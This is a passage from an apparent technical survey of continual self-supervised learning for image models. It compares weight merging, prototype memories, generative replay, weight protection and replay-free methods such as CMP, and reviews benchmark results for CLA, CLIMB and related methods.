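Accuracy here is the chance of picking the right task multiplied by the chance of then picking the right class within it. With Barlow Twins, CroMo-Mixup raised task accuracy to 72.1%, from 69.0% for CaSSLe with stored images, and within-task accuracy to 90.7%, from 88.5%. Its overall gain therefore came from both less confusion between tasks and better separation of classes within them.

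Blending may not explain the whole gain, because the loss also contrasts new images with stored ones, which helped Osiris without any blending. Applying the same loss to unblended pairs would separate the two effects. Training ran for 350 to 750 epochs per task, and the method needs known task boundaries, which Mushtaq and colleagues acknowledge are unrealistic when tasks change smoothly.

ASCL, introduced in *Adaptive Self-Supervised Continual Learning*, tackles overfitting to the buffer instead. According to Masip and colleagues, it builds on LUMP and alters stored images with varying strength to make the buffer more diverse. It also uses a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which in its standard version minimises

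$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon).$$

This is the highest loss that any weight change $\epsilon$ up to size $\rho$ can produce. Minimising it favours flat regions, where the network is less likely to depend on details of a few stored images.

### When does averaging weights keep both abilities?

Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be a network's weights before training on new data, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ its weights afterwards. Merging gives

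$$\theta=w\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the old and new weights each minimize their own loss, and both losses are quadratic along the line between them. A merged network that averages the old and new weights in proportions $w$ and $1-w$ then has a fraction $(1-w)^2$ of the new network's forgetting and loses a fraction $w^2$ of its improvement on new data.

| Share of old weights, $w$ | Forgetting that remains | New learning that remains |
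|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 19% |

Averaging the old and new weights equally removes three quarters of the forgetting but also a quarter of the new learning. It requires no old images or extra training.

The average can also fail completely, even if both networks are perfect. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, with input weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives weights of −1 and 1 and the same outputs. Averaging the two networks makes both input weights zero, so the network halfway between these two solutions outputs zero for every number and has high loss.

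Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) note in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* that researchers usually merge networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint. Good solutions reached from a shared starting point often have a path of low loss between them, a property called linear mode connectivity when the path is straight. Early in a stream, an encoder that starts from random weights changes far more than a pretrained one, so averaging its early and late versions is probably riskier.

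### Merging large vision-language models

The largest tests of merging use CLIP models and captioned images. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) introduced the FoMo-in-Flux benchmark, which has 41 datasets for training and 22 held out to test whether the model keeps its original abilities. Many captions include the names of the classes, so the training is not unsupervised.

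The main experiments updated a pretrained CLIP model 20 times. About a third of the data for each update was new, a third came from earlier updates, and a third from the original pretraining collection. Ordinary training on this mixture was best for learning the new material, but the model lost much of its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

Two merging rules gave a better balance. EMA merging starts each update from the merged weights and averages the result back into them. The other rule starts each update from the original pretrained weights and averages the result into the merged model. In both, the old merged weights made up 85% to 95% of each average. Accuracy on the held-out datasets rose during the first updates and ended slightly above its starting level, although the models learned less new material than with ordinary training.

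Udandarao and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether merging could replace sequential training. They trained a separate copy of the original model for each of the 20 tasks, then merged the copies. The table gives overall scores, which combine accuracy on the training and held-out datasets.

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Separate copies, merged | 54.6% |
| Separate copies trained with replay, merged | 58.2% |
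| The same, with more weight on recent copies | 58.9% |
| One model trained in sequence with replay, no merging | 59.1% |

Replay added 3.6 points to merging, but even the best version did not quite match replay alone. A simple average of 20 copies keeps only a twentieth of each copy's weight changes, so most of what each copy learned is lost unless several tasks require similar changes.

Merging worked better when training also continued from the merged weights. Of the eight strategies Udandarao and colleagues compared, using an EMA merge both as the starting point for each task and as the final model gave the best balance between new learning and retention. Simple averaging did about as well as more elaborate merging rules. With larger models, up to 1.37 billion weights, this strategy learned about as much as ordinary sequential training and retained more of the original abilities.

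The TiC-CLIP experiments of Garg and colleagues also suggest that averaging weights is a weak substitute for replaying old data, since it helped much less on data from earlier years.

### A teacher made from two networks

Möllenbrok and colleagues combined both kinds of interpolation in CoSMAE, a method for masked autoencoders. It trains on blended images, as LUMP does, and also distils from a teacher whose weights are a random mixture of the current encoder's and those saved after the previous task. A projector maps the current features to the teacher's, as in PFR. The mixed network is used only as a teacher, and the tests use the trained encoder.

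The table gives mean average precision on the separate aerial photographs after all four tasks.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 61.1% |
| Blended images only | 63.8% |
| Mixed teacher only | 66.9% |
| Both | 67.7% |

The teacher contributed much more than the blended images, but most of its benefit may come from distillation in general. In a separate comparison, PFR, whose teacher is just the old encoder, reached 66.3%, against 67.3% for CoSMAE. CoSMAE's lead had been larger after the second task, at 4.9 points.

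A teacher made by mixing the weights of the old and current encoders equally did about as well as the old encoder alone, and drawing the proportion uniformly at random did worse. Drawing it from a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.4$ worked best. This distribution often makes the teacher almost identical to one of the two encoders, and when the teacher is close to the current encoder, distillation hardly restricts learning. Part of the gain may therefore come from relaxing the restriction at random. Using a teacher that switches between the two encoders without mixing them could test this.

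CoSMAE took 37% longer to train than the unprotected network. Its test used photographs from outside the training sequence, so it measured how useful the features were in general and did not directly measure forgetting.

### Merging on unlabelled streams

Few experiments have tested merging on purely unlabelled data. Masip and colleagues say it has received limited attention in continual self-supervised learning. The three merging studies they describe, TiC-CLIP, FoMo-in-Flux and the work of Udandarao and colleagues, all use captions and separate training stages. The nearest case on a stream is ROID, the test-time adaptation method that keeps blending its weights with the original ones, but it starts from a classifier trained with labels.

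CLIMB and CLA-E already maintain a weighted average of past networks, the EMA copy that serves as their teacher. With little extra computation, a first test could probe this copy alongside the trained encoder throughout the stream to see whether the average retains more.

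## Can a learner retain old knowledge without storing past samples?

Distillation and weight averaging can work without stored images because they keep an old network instead. A learner can also avoid a permanent archive of images by keeping averaged image fragments, training a generator to produce images like the old ones, or limiting how its weights change. But most of the evidence for these methods comes from small, simple images or from training with many passes through the data.

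### STAM: prototypes made of averaged patches

Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Progressive Learning and the STAM Architecture*, designed STAM (Self-Taught Associative Memory) to learn in a single pass over the data, with no labels, task boundaries or stored samples. STAM cuts each image into small overlapping patches and groups similar patches into clusters, without an encoder. It keeps only the centre of each cluster, or prototype, which is a weighted average of patches.

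STAM sorts patches into short-term and long-term memory by much the same rules as the later PCMC, but it compares pixels instead of encoder features. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, it uses patches 8, 13 and 20 pixels wide and handles each size separately. A patch that is far from every prototype of its size starts a new prototype in short-term memory, which has room for 400 of each size. Any other patch matches the nearest prototype, which moves a tenth of the way towards the patch if it is in short-term memory. Once a short-term prototype has more than 30 matches, STAM copies it to long-term memory, where the copy never changes.

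After 30 matches, the original patch makes up $0.9^{30}\approx4\%$ of the prototype, so STAM stores a blend of patches rather than a piece of any one image. Later data cannot overwrite a long-term prototype, and unusual patches usually disappear from short-term memory before they get enough matches to enter long-term memory.

STAM needs a few labelled images to link its prototypes to classes. Each patch of a labelled image strengthens the link between the image's class and the nearest long-term prototype, by an amount that shrinks with distance. STAM then rescales each prototype's links so that they add up to 1. If a prototype's links are 0.6 for the digit 3, 0.3 for the digit 8 and 0.1 for all others together, every test patch that matches it votes for 3 with a weight of 0.6. A patch votes only if its prototype's strongest link exceeds chance by more than 0.15, so with ten classes the link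 must be above 0.25. STAM averages the votes for each patch size, adds up the three averages and picks the class with the highest total.

Smith and colleagues tested STAM on streams that introduced two classes at a time. They compared it with GEM, which stores samples, and MAS, which protects important weights. Both trained a deep network to predict how an image had been rotated, and received the task boundaries. With ten labelled images per class, STAM was consistently more accurate on MNIST and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. Its lead was smaller on SVHN, and all three methods did poorly on CIFAR-10. The deep networks made only one pass through the data, so too little training may have hurt their accuracy more than forgetting did.

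Tests that removed or changed parts of STAM give better evidence that freezing the prototypes protects them. Without long-term memory, accuracy hardly changed during the first two phases of the stream but dropped clearly in the last three. Accuracy also fell when the long-term prototypes kept moving at the short-term rate, because new classes took over the prototypes of old ones.

STAM's main weakness is that it compares pixels. Two photographs of one dog in different poses can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a dog and a cat in the same pose. An encoder can learn to ignore such differences, but STAM has no encoder, so it cannot improve its measure of similarity or start from a pretrained network. PCMC and CLIMB add an encoder to the two memories, so they have to store patches or whole images. Taylor and colleagues found that PCMC outperformed STAM on larger photographs, though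 PCMC also had long offline training.

The prototypes also take up space. On SVHN, STAM learned about 3,000 long-term prototypes of each size, which together contain as many pixels as 1,800 of the greyscale images. Accuracy was almost the same with a third as many prototypes, but STAM's long-term memory has no upper limit.

### A map whose units protect themselves

A self-organising map has a fixed number of units arranged in a grid, each holding a prototype of a whole image. For every input, the map finds the unit with the most similar prototype and moves the prototypes of that unit and its grid neighbours towards the input. Different units respond to different inputs, so one might expect little forgetting.

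Vaidya, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-mimetic Task-free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps*, found that ordinary self-organizing maps forget badly. Images of different digits share a black background, so a new digit often resembles an old digit's prototype more than an unused unit. The old digit's unit then wins and shifts toward the new digit, while much of the map stays unused.

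Their continual self-organising map (CSOM) also records how much each pixel has varied among the inputs a unit has learned from. If $m$ is the unit's value for a pixel and $\omega^2$ its running variance, a new value $x$ updates the variance by

$$\omega^2\leftarrow\lambda\,\omega^2+(1-\lambda)(x-m)^2.$$

The map then measures distance as $(x-m)^2/\omega$, summed over all pixels. Suppose a trained unit differs from the input by 0.5 at one pixel and has $\omega=0.1$ there, while an unused unit differs by 0.7 and has $\omega=0.71$. The scaled distances are 2.5 and 0.69, so the unused unit wins even though its value is further from the input. A unit that has specialised in one kind of image therefore matches only very similar inputs, and new material goes to other units.

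Each unit also has its own learning rate and radius of influence over neighbours. Both shrink each time the unit wins, so heavily used units change less while unused ones can still learn quickly. In an ordinary map, these settings shrink for all units at once.

Vaidya and colleagues presented one class at a time, in a single pass. The table gives final accuracy, with learning accuracy in brackets.

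| Dataset | Ordinary map | CSOM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.9% (46.4%) | 85.0% (92.3%) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32.1% (57.5%) | 75.1% (88.2%) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 23.7% (54.0%) | 81.6% (88.6%) |

Much of CSOM's gain over the ordinary map came from learning each class better. On MNIST, the ordinary map recognised fewer than half of a class's test images even just after training on that class. CSOM also forgot less, with its accuracy falling 7 points from its peak compared with 35 for the ordinary map. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because CSOM generally had more units (1,225 compared with 400 on Kuzushiji-MNIST).

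On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, CSOM reached 31.3%, slightly more than the 29.5% that Vaidya and colleagues measured for SCALE. This is weak evidence of good features, since *RanDumb* showed that even a random transformation of raw pixels can outperform networks trained on a stream. CSOM also used the training labels to name its units, though not to learn. The CIFAR-10 map shown in the paper has 10,000 units, one for every five training images. Each unit stores a mean and a variance for every pixel, so the map holds about 20 million numbers, more than the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18.

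A fixed-size map will also eventually run out of free units. Vaidya and colleagues report that classes seen early take up more units than later ones. They prove that changes to the map become smaller over time, which helps retention, but a map that has almost stopped changing cannot learn much.

### Inventing old images for rehearsal

In generative replay, the learner trains a model to generate images like those it has seen, then mixes the generated images into later training. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) introduced CURL, which does this without labels. CURL is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an image into a point $z$ in a low-dimensional space and a decoder turns such points back into images. In CURL, these points form clusters, each with its own Gaussian distribution.

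CURL generates an image by choosing a cluster at random, favoring frequently used ones, and decoding a random point from it. Training alternates between batches of real images and batches generated by an earlier snapshot of the model. CURL also sets aside real images that the model fits poorly. Once it has enough of them, it copies the cluster that fits them best and trains the copy on them. CURL therefore does store a few real images, but only temporarily.

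The main problem is that each snapshot is trained partly on samples generated by the previous one, so errors carry over from one snapshot to the next. If each round preserves 98% of what the model knew about an old class, 82% remains after 10 rounds but only 13% after 100. Taking fewer snapshots doesn't fully solve this, because a snapshot must be recent enough to include the latest material.

Rao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by presenting one digit at a time and varying when they took the snapshots. Cluster accuracy is the share of images classified correctly if each image is labelled with the most common digit in its cluster.

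| Timing of snapshots | Clusters | Cluster accuracy | kNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative replay | 56 | 45.4% | 82.5% |
| At each change of digit | 25 | 77.7% | 93.7% |
| Ten times as often | 38 | 49.1% | 85.1% |
| Before adding a cluster | 35 | 57.8% | 87.9% |

Taking snapshots frequently removed most of the benefit of replay. Taking one before each new cluster requires no task boundaries. In these figures, this rule recovers only about a third of the lost performance, although Rao and colleagues write that it largely recovers the loss. Cluster accuracy with this rule was 64.9% when the digits blended into one another, so gradual changes caused no extra difficulty.

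CURL also creates far more clusters than there are digits. *Deep Bayesian Unsupervised Lifelong Learning* (2021) calls this over-clustering a major drawback and replaces CURL's fixed threshold with a probabilistic rule for adding clusters.

CURL was tested only on MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. On Omniglot, replay raised kNN accuracy only from 18.1% to 23.7%, even with ideally timed snapshots. Generative replay is harder to apply to photographs because the generator has to produce details that an encoder can ignore, such as the texture of a lawn behind a dog. An encoder trained on the generated images may also learn the generator's errors. A stronger generator, such as a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, should lose less information with each round of replay. But it would need a lot of training and could also forget if it learned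 from the same stream.

Seeing the data only once is a further obstacle. Rao and colleagues trained CURL for 10,000 steps on each digit. When Smith and colleagues tried it on their single-pass streams, its performance collapsed. They attribute this to the lack of repeated training and to the arrival of more than one new class at a time.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017, keeps no images and generates none. After training on old data, it saves the weights $\theta^*$ and estimates how important each one is. Training on new data then minimises

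$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to weight $i$. It estimates the curvature of the old loss along that weight. The penalty therefore pulls a weight more strongly toward its old value when that weight matters more for fitting the old data.

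A single weight shows the cost. Suppose its old value is 0 and the new loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which would move it to 1. With the penalty, it stops at

$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+\lambda F}.$$

If $\lambda F=9$, the weight moves a tenth of the way and achieves 19% of the possible improvement on new data. Averaging the old and new weights, with 90% on the old ones, makes the same compromise. Unlike this averaging, EWC sets the compromise separately for each weight, so unimportant weights can still move freely.

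Because EWC treats each weight separately, it can also block harmless changes. If the old loss depends only on the difference between two weights, raising both by the same amount leaves that loss unchanged. EWC still penalises the change because each weight looks important by itself. As tasks accumulate, more weights become important and fewer remain available for new learning.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training, from how much changes to that weight have lowered the loss. MAS, the method compared with STAM, estimates importance from how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight.

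In supervised learning, weight protection can fail completely. Rao and colleagues list published results for MNIST digits arriving in five pairs. When the network chose among all ten digits, the weight-protection methods EWC and SI both scored 20.0%, about what a network that recognised only the last pair would score. Generative replay reached 91.2%. When the network was also given each digit's pair, EWC scored 98.6% and SI 99.1%, so they had preserved the distinctions within each pair but not between pairs.

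This failure doesn't necessarily apply to label-free learning, where no classifier trains along the stream. SI reduced forgetting in the SimSiam experiments of Madaan and colleagues, but those networks trained for 200 epochs per task. Drawing on a wider set of studies, Masip and colleagues conclude that weight protection may occasionally improve retention, but with poor plasticity. They also report that EWC and SI did worse than other approaches in large tests with images and text.

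EWC has the same problem as CaSSLe on a stream without boundaries, because there is no set moment to save the reference weights. Rao and colleagues describe a version of MAS that detects suitable moments by itself, but it keeps a buffer of difficult examples to estimate importance.

### Adding or freezing parts of the network

A network can also protect old knowledge by freezing its existing weights and adding new ones. Progressive neural networks add a new network for each task, with connections that let it use the features of earlier networks. The drawback is that the model grows with every task.

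Branch-Tuning avoids this growth. As Masip and colleagues describe it, the method freezes the existing layers during a new task and trains a temporary branch beside them. It then folds the branch into the original network. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and a branch with weights $B$, this is simple, because

$$Wx+Bx=(W+B)x.$$

Folding the branch in leaves the network no larger, but it changes the output for an old input $x$ by $Bx$, so it can still cause forgetting. If the branch could make any change to $W$, training it would be much like training the layer directly. Protection against forgetting therefore has to come from limits on what the branch can change.

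Masip and colleagues also survey methods that adjust the network's structure. KIERA adds layers, units and clusters as the data change, while PTLF gradually freezes layers whose features are similar across tasks. Like a frozen encoder, frozen layers cannot adapt when new data require different features. Masip and colleagues warn that many architectural methods depend on clear task boundaries and may do poorly online.

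*A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2020) shows that a model can grow without being told where tasks begin and end, though it uses labels. Its method, CN-DPM, uses small expert networks, each with a generator that estimates how likely an image is under that expert. It adds an expert when the existing ones explain new data poorly. After one pass through Split CIFAR-100, CN-DPM reached 20.1% accuracy, compared with 10.0% for reservoir replay and 20.5% for training on shuffled data.

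The number of experts in CN-DPM depended on the variety of the data, not the length of training. With suitable settings, it created five experts for the five pairs of MNIST digits, even when each task lasted ten times as long. A less sensitive setting produced about three experts and cut accuracy from 93% to 54%, so CN-DPM could perform poorly on an unpredictable stream. It also needed storage for 1,000 samples and trained each new expert for several epochs.

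### Many patches in place of a buffer

A replay buffer also makes training batches larger and more varied. Cignoni, Cossu and colleagues (2025), in *Replay-free Online Continual Learning with Self-Supervised MultiPatches*, tested whether the current images alone could provide enough variety. Their method, Continual MultiPatches (CMP), takes 20 differently altered patches from each image instead of the usual two views. If $z_i$ is the representation of patch $i$ and $\bar z$ the average over the image's patches, the loss is

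$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}(z_i,\bar z)-\beta R(Z),\qquad R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{d}{b\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\right).$$

The first term pulls each patch towards the average. The second rewards features that spread over many directions, which stops all patches from getting the same representation. Here $Z$ collects the representations, $d$ is their length, $b$ is the batch size and $\epsilon$ is a chosen level of precision. (The printed loss adds the second term, but with a positive $\beta$ that would reward collapse.)

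The experiments made a single pass through the data in batches of ten images, without task boundaries. CMP trained on 200 patches per step. The replay methods added 90 stored images to the ten new ones and made two views of each, for a total of 200 views. The table shows final linear-probe accuracy with 20 tasks.

| Training | SimSiam, CIFAR-100 | SimSiam, ImageNet-100 | BYOL, CIFAR-100 | BYOL, ImageNet-100 |
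|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 17.9% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| Latest 90 images | 25.5% | 30.0% | 27.6% | 29.8% |
| Reservoir of 500 | 29.1% | 33.5% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| Reservoir of 2,000 | 27.6% | 39.5% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| CMP | 30.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 46.3% |

CMP with BYOL had the highest accuracy on both datasets. Its lead was clear on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-100 its lead over the smaller reservoir was within the variation between runs. With SimSiam on ImageNet-100, CMP only matched the smaller reservoir and was six points behind the larger one.

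Cignoni and colleagues suggest that a method able to learn online also limits forgetting without revisiting old samples. Their results support the claim about learning more strongly than the one about forgetting. A buffer of the latest 90 images covers only nine batches, yet it produced well over half of the best reservoir's gain in every column of the table. Most of the benefit of replay in this test therefore came from larger batches, which CMP also provides. The table gives only final accuracy, and CMP's loss uses nothing from earlier in the stream.

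CMP's advantage may also depend on a small computing budget. In the later CLA experiments, ordinary replay with SimSiam passed 40% on CIFAR-100 when it used about four times as many views per incoming batch.

Ordered video would be a much harder test, because twenty patches from each of ten nearly identical frames show only one scene. A loss that rewards spread-out features could distort the features learned from such a batch, as could other losses that rely on batch statistics.

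### Which of these work in a single pass without boundaries?

| Method | Single pass | No boundaries | Most complex images in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAM | Yes | Yes | ImageNet photographs, where PCMC did better |
| CSOM | Yes | Yes | Greyscale CIFAR-10 |
| CURL | No | Yes, with weaker results | Handwritten characters |
| EWC and SI | Possible, with little evidence | Not in their usual form | Photographs, with many epochs |
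| Branch-Tuning | Designed for separate tasks | No | Photographs split into tasks |
| CMP | Yes | Yes | ImageNet-100 photographs |

STAM and CSOM have the best evidence of retention under these conditions, but only on simple images. For photographs, CMP is the most promising because it trains an encoder that can improve with the data. It could be combined with the alignment loss of CLA-b, which also needs no stored images. Comparing CMP's relative forgetting on early tasks with and without that loss would show whether a learner without a buffer needs separate protection for old knowledge once it has enough variety to learn from.

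## Which methods hold up when data order, memory and compute are the same?

Most of the results so far come from papers that each used their own stream, buffer size and training time. Several groups have run many methods side by side, but they differed in which conditions they held equal.

### Ordered video with a small buffer

Yu and colleagues' EVOLVE experiments first tested five self-supervised losses with plain replay. A ResNet-18 was trained from random weights in a single pass over the stream. Each batch combined 128 new images with 128 drawn from a reservoir of 256. The tests covered all classes from the start, so useful learning should have raised accuracy.

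On CIFAR-10, SimCLR and VICReg improved steadily even when the classes arrived in sequence. On Stream-51 video in its original order, kNN accuracy fell during training with all five losses. The two best, Barlow Twins and BYOL, ended at 18.0% and 17.2%, below the 21.8% of a network with random weights. SimCLR and VICReg improved when the same video was shuffled.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the networks could not retain critical knowledge from the unlabelled stream. But failed learning explains the result better than forgetting does, because a network with random weights has no knowledge to lose. The buffer also held only about five images per class.

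They then added other methods to the same losses. These are the final kNN accuracies on two ordered video streams in which some classes appear for much longer than others.

| Method | CORe50, SimCLR | CORe50, VICReg | Stream-51, SimCLR | Stream-51, VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 24.7% | 25.9% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| SI | 19.4% | 16.3% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| CaSSLe | 14.7% (doubtful) | 26.7% | 14.7% (doubtful) | 12.6% |
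| LUMP | 27.1% | 30.2% | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| EVOLVE | 44.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 24.8% |

The published CaSSLe figures probably contain a copying error. For four of the five losses, the kNN entries for CORe50 and Stream-51 are identical, including their standard deviations, so at least one set is unreliable. CaSSLe was also at a disadvantage because it received no task boundaries and had to use the network from the previous batch as its teacher.

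LUMP, which blends new images with stored ones, beat plain replay in all four columns, but its benefit depended on the loss. With BYOL, SimSiam and Barlow Twins, it lowered kNN accuracy on both video datasets, by up to 13 points for Barlow Twins on CORe50. On Tiny-ImageNet, where neighbouring images are unrelated photographs, it lowered SimCLR's accuracy by three points and raised VICReg's by less than one.

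One possible reason is that blending near-identical frames with different stored images makes the frames less alike. That should help SimCLR, which pushes images apart, and VICReg, which requires features to vary within the batch. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Barlow Twins also depends on variation within the batch and lost the most.

EVOLVE's lead is large, but its four ImageNet-trained experts gave it information that the other methods lacked, so the result doesn't show that it makes better use of the stream.

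Linear probes and kNN rank some methods differently. With plain replay on Stream-51, BYOL came second of the five losses by kNN but fourth by linear probe, with 27.7% accuracy to Barlow Twins' 51.4%. Adding DER, which keeps the features of stored images from changing, lowered BYOL's kNN accuracy from 17.1% to 16.0% but raised its probe accuracy from 27.7% to 37.5%. A linear probe can give more weight to the useful features, whereas kNN compares images using all of them. LUMP's gains with SimCLR and VICReg on Stream-51 are more convincing because they appeared in both tests.

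### SCALE's lead and its starting advantage

Yu and colleagues had earlier compared SCALE with CaSSLe, LUMP, STAM and several adapted supervised methods on five kinds of single-pass streams of photographs. The methods that store images could hold 1,280. SCALE had the highest kNN accuracy on every kind of stream, leading the best alternative by 1.3 to 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 to 5.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. STAM, which stores averaged patches and has no encoder, was the next best overall.

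All the competing continual-learning methods except STAM used SimCLR's loss. Training with SCALE's own contrastive loss beat training with SimCLR's by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10, even without protection against forgetting. LUMP and CaSSLe therefore started with a large disadvantage unrelated to how well they preserve old knowledge.

Co2L, a supervised method that also combines a contrastive loss with distillation, came much closer to SCALE. After Yu and colleagues removed its use of labels, it scored 30.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 32.2% and 31.3% for SCALE.

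### Counting the computation

Neither of these comparisons fixed the amount of training by a common measure. Cignoni and colleagues introduced one for CLA, which they call Cumulative Backward Passes. This backward-pass budget is

$$n_v\times n_p\times\frac{N}{b_s}\times b,$$

where $n_v$ is the number of views per image, $n_p$ the number of training steps per incoming batch, $N$ the number of images in the stream, $b_s$ the number of new images per batch, and $b$ the total number of images per step, including stored ones.

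For CIFAR-100, they set aside a tenth of the 50,000 training images, which leaves 4,500 batches of ten. With two views, three steps per batch, and 128 stored images beside the ten new ones, the budget is

$$2\times3\times4{,}500\times138=3{,}726{,}000.$$

With the same amount of compute, a network trained on shuffled data can make about 42 passes through the dataset, so it has much freer access to the data.

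Methods with the same compute budget can make different numbers of updates. Three steps on ten images use as much compute as one step on 30 images (270,000 in total on CIFAR-100), but the first makes 13,500 updates and the second 4,500. The measure also leaves out the teacher's forward passes and the time spent choosing which images to store.

Cignoni and colleagues ran the replay methods at this low budget, with 30 images per step, and at the high budget above. These are final linear-probe accuracies after 20 tasks. Osiris-R and SCALE used their own contrastive losses, and the other methods used SimCLR.

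| Training | CIFAR-100, low budget | CIFAR-100, high budget | ImageNet-100, low budget | ImageNet-100, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 22.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 33.3% |
| Osiris-R | 24.1% | 35.4% | 23.5% | 38.7% |
| Reservoir replay | 24.5% | 40.9% | 27.4% | 39.2% |
| MinRed | 25.9% | 41.7% | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| CaSSLe with replay and known boundaries | 27.0% | 40.1% | 31.7% | 40.6% |
| CLA-R | 26.5% | 42.6% | 30.9% | 44.2% |
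| CLA-E | 26.7% | 42.0% | 30.6% | 45.1% |
| Shuffled data | 25.6% | 42.9% | 30.1% | 48.5% |

The best method changed with the budget. CaSSLe was slightly ahead at the low budget, when it was also given the task boundaries, but fell behind both versions of CLA at the high budget. On CIFAR-100, moving to the high budget raised MinRed by about 16 points but SCALE by only 6.5.

SCALE probably gained so little because it uses stored images only as negatives, so only new images supply positive pairs. In its original tests, half the images in each step were new. At the high budget only ten of 138 were new, but all 138 counted towards the backward-pass total. Cignoni and colleagues also replaced SCALE's usual selection rule with a reservoir to save computation, which may have lowered its accuracy further.

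At the low budget, LUMP did about as well as training without a buffer. With three steps on batches of ten, it scored 25.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.2% for SimCLR alone.

### The comparison with CLIMB

Lefebvre and colleagues adopted the high budget for CLIMB and gave every method a memory of 2,500 images. They tested 20 tasks of five classes, and also 100 tasks of one class each, using the same images. The networks trained on shuffled data reached 50.5% on CIFAR-100 and 53.9% on ImageNet-100. The final linear-probe accuracies on the streams were:

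| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | CIFAR-100, 100 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 31.3% | 31.1% | 33.4% | 28.1% |
| Osiris-R | 37.7% | 35.5% | 42.7% | 39.4% |
| MinRed | 43.9% | 43.5% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| CLA-R | 42.9% | 42.3% | 49.9% | 45.8% |
| CLA-E | 41.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% |
| CLIMB | 44.1% | 43.4% | 52.9% | 50.2% |

On CIFAR-100, CLIMB and MinRed performed almost equally well. CLIMB's average over the stream was significantly higher with 20 tasks, at 41.3%, but with 100 tasks CLIMB, CLA-R and MinRed were all between 38% and 39%. MinRed does not use distillation, so the more elaborate methods added little on these small images.

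The differences between methods were clearer on ImageNet-100. CLIMB finished within about a point of shuffled training on 20 tasks, and it lost less accuracy than either version of CLA when the stream was divided into 100 tasks. Its lead over CLA-E grew from 1.9 points with 20 tasks to 3.6 with 50. Lefebvre and colleagues attribute this to CLA's FIFO buffer, which holds only recent images.

In the printed figures, the lead did not grow further after that. It was 3.4 points with 100 tasks, but this may reflect another copying error, because CLA-E's final score and standard deviation match those for 50 tasks to two decimal places. The stream averages are not duplicated, and they also show CLIMB's lead widening from 20 to 50 tasks and then narrowing slightly.

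Conditions were only partly equal for PCMC. Lefebvre and colleagues removed its offline pretraining but kept its sleep phases, so it used far more computation than the other methods, and its memory grew to between 6,000 and 15,000 patches. It still reached only 39.4% on ImageNet-100 with 20 tasks. On CIFAR-100 it scored 43.0%, close to the best.

### When tasks differ in length

In another test, the number of classes per task varied at random, between 1 and 12 for a stream of 20 tasks. Each method ran 20 times with different sequences.

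| Method | CIFAR-100, stream average | CIFAR-100, final | ImageNet-100, stream average | ImageNet-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiris-R | 33.4% | 36.9% | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| MinRed | 38.8% | 43.4% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| CLA-R | 39.3% | 42.4% | 43.7% | 48.7% |
| CLA-E | 37.0% | 41.2% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| CLIMB | 39.0% | 43.6% | 48.0% | 52.2% |

CLIMB lost its lead in the CIFAR-100 stream average. Its average was 2.3 points lower than with equal tasks, while those of CLA-R and MinRed were about half a point lower. CLIMB's settings came from a search on equal tasks, so tuning to that arrangement may explain part of its earlier lead.

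On ImageNet-100, the methods ranked in the same order, and CLIMB remained clearly ahead. This is stronger evidence for CLIMB's memory than the original 20-task result, because it covers four times as many runs and the settings were not tuned for these sequences.

### Are these methods ranked by how much they forget?

The forgetting scores in CLIMB's tests explain little of the methods' ranking. Lefebvre and colleagues calculated forgetting for each task as accuracy just after training on it minus final accuracy. The average was negative for every method on both datasets, from −1.6 to −7.3 points, so accuracy on old tasks generally improved during later training.

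On ImageNet-100 with 20 tasks, MinRed had the best forgetting score, −5.6, but finished almost eight points below CLA-E, which had the worst forgetting score, −1.6. A method that learns a task poorly at first has more room to improve on it later. These comparisons therefore mainly measure how well the methods learn from a stream with limited computation, and are less useful for judging which method would best preserve knowledge that later data do not reinforce.

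### Why papers disagree about the best method

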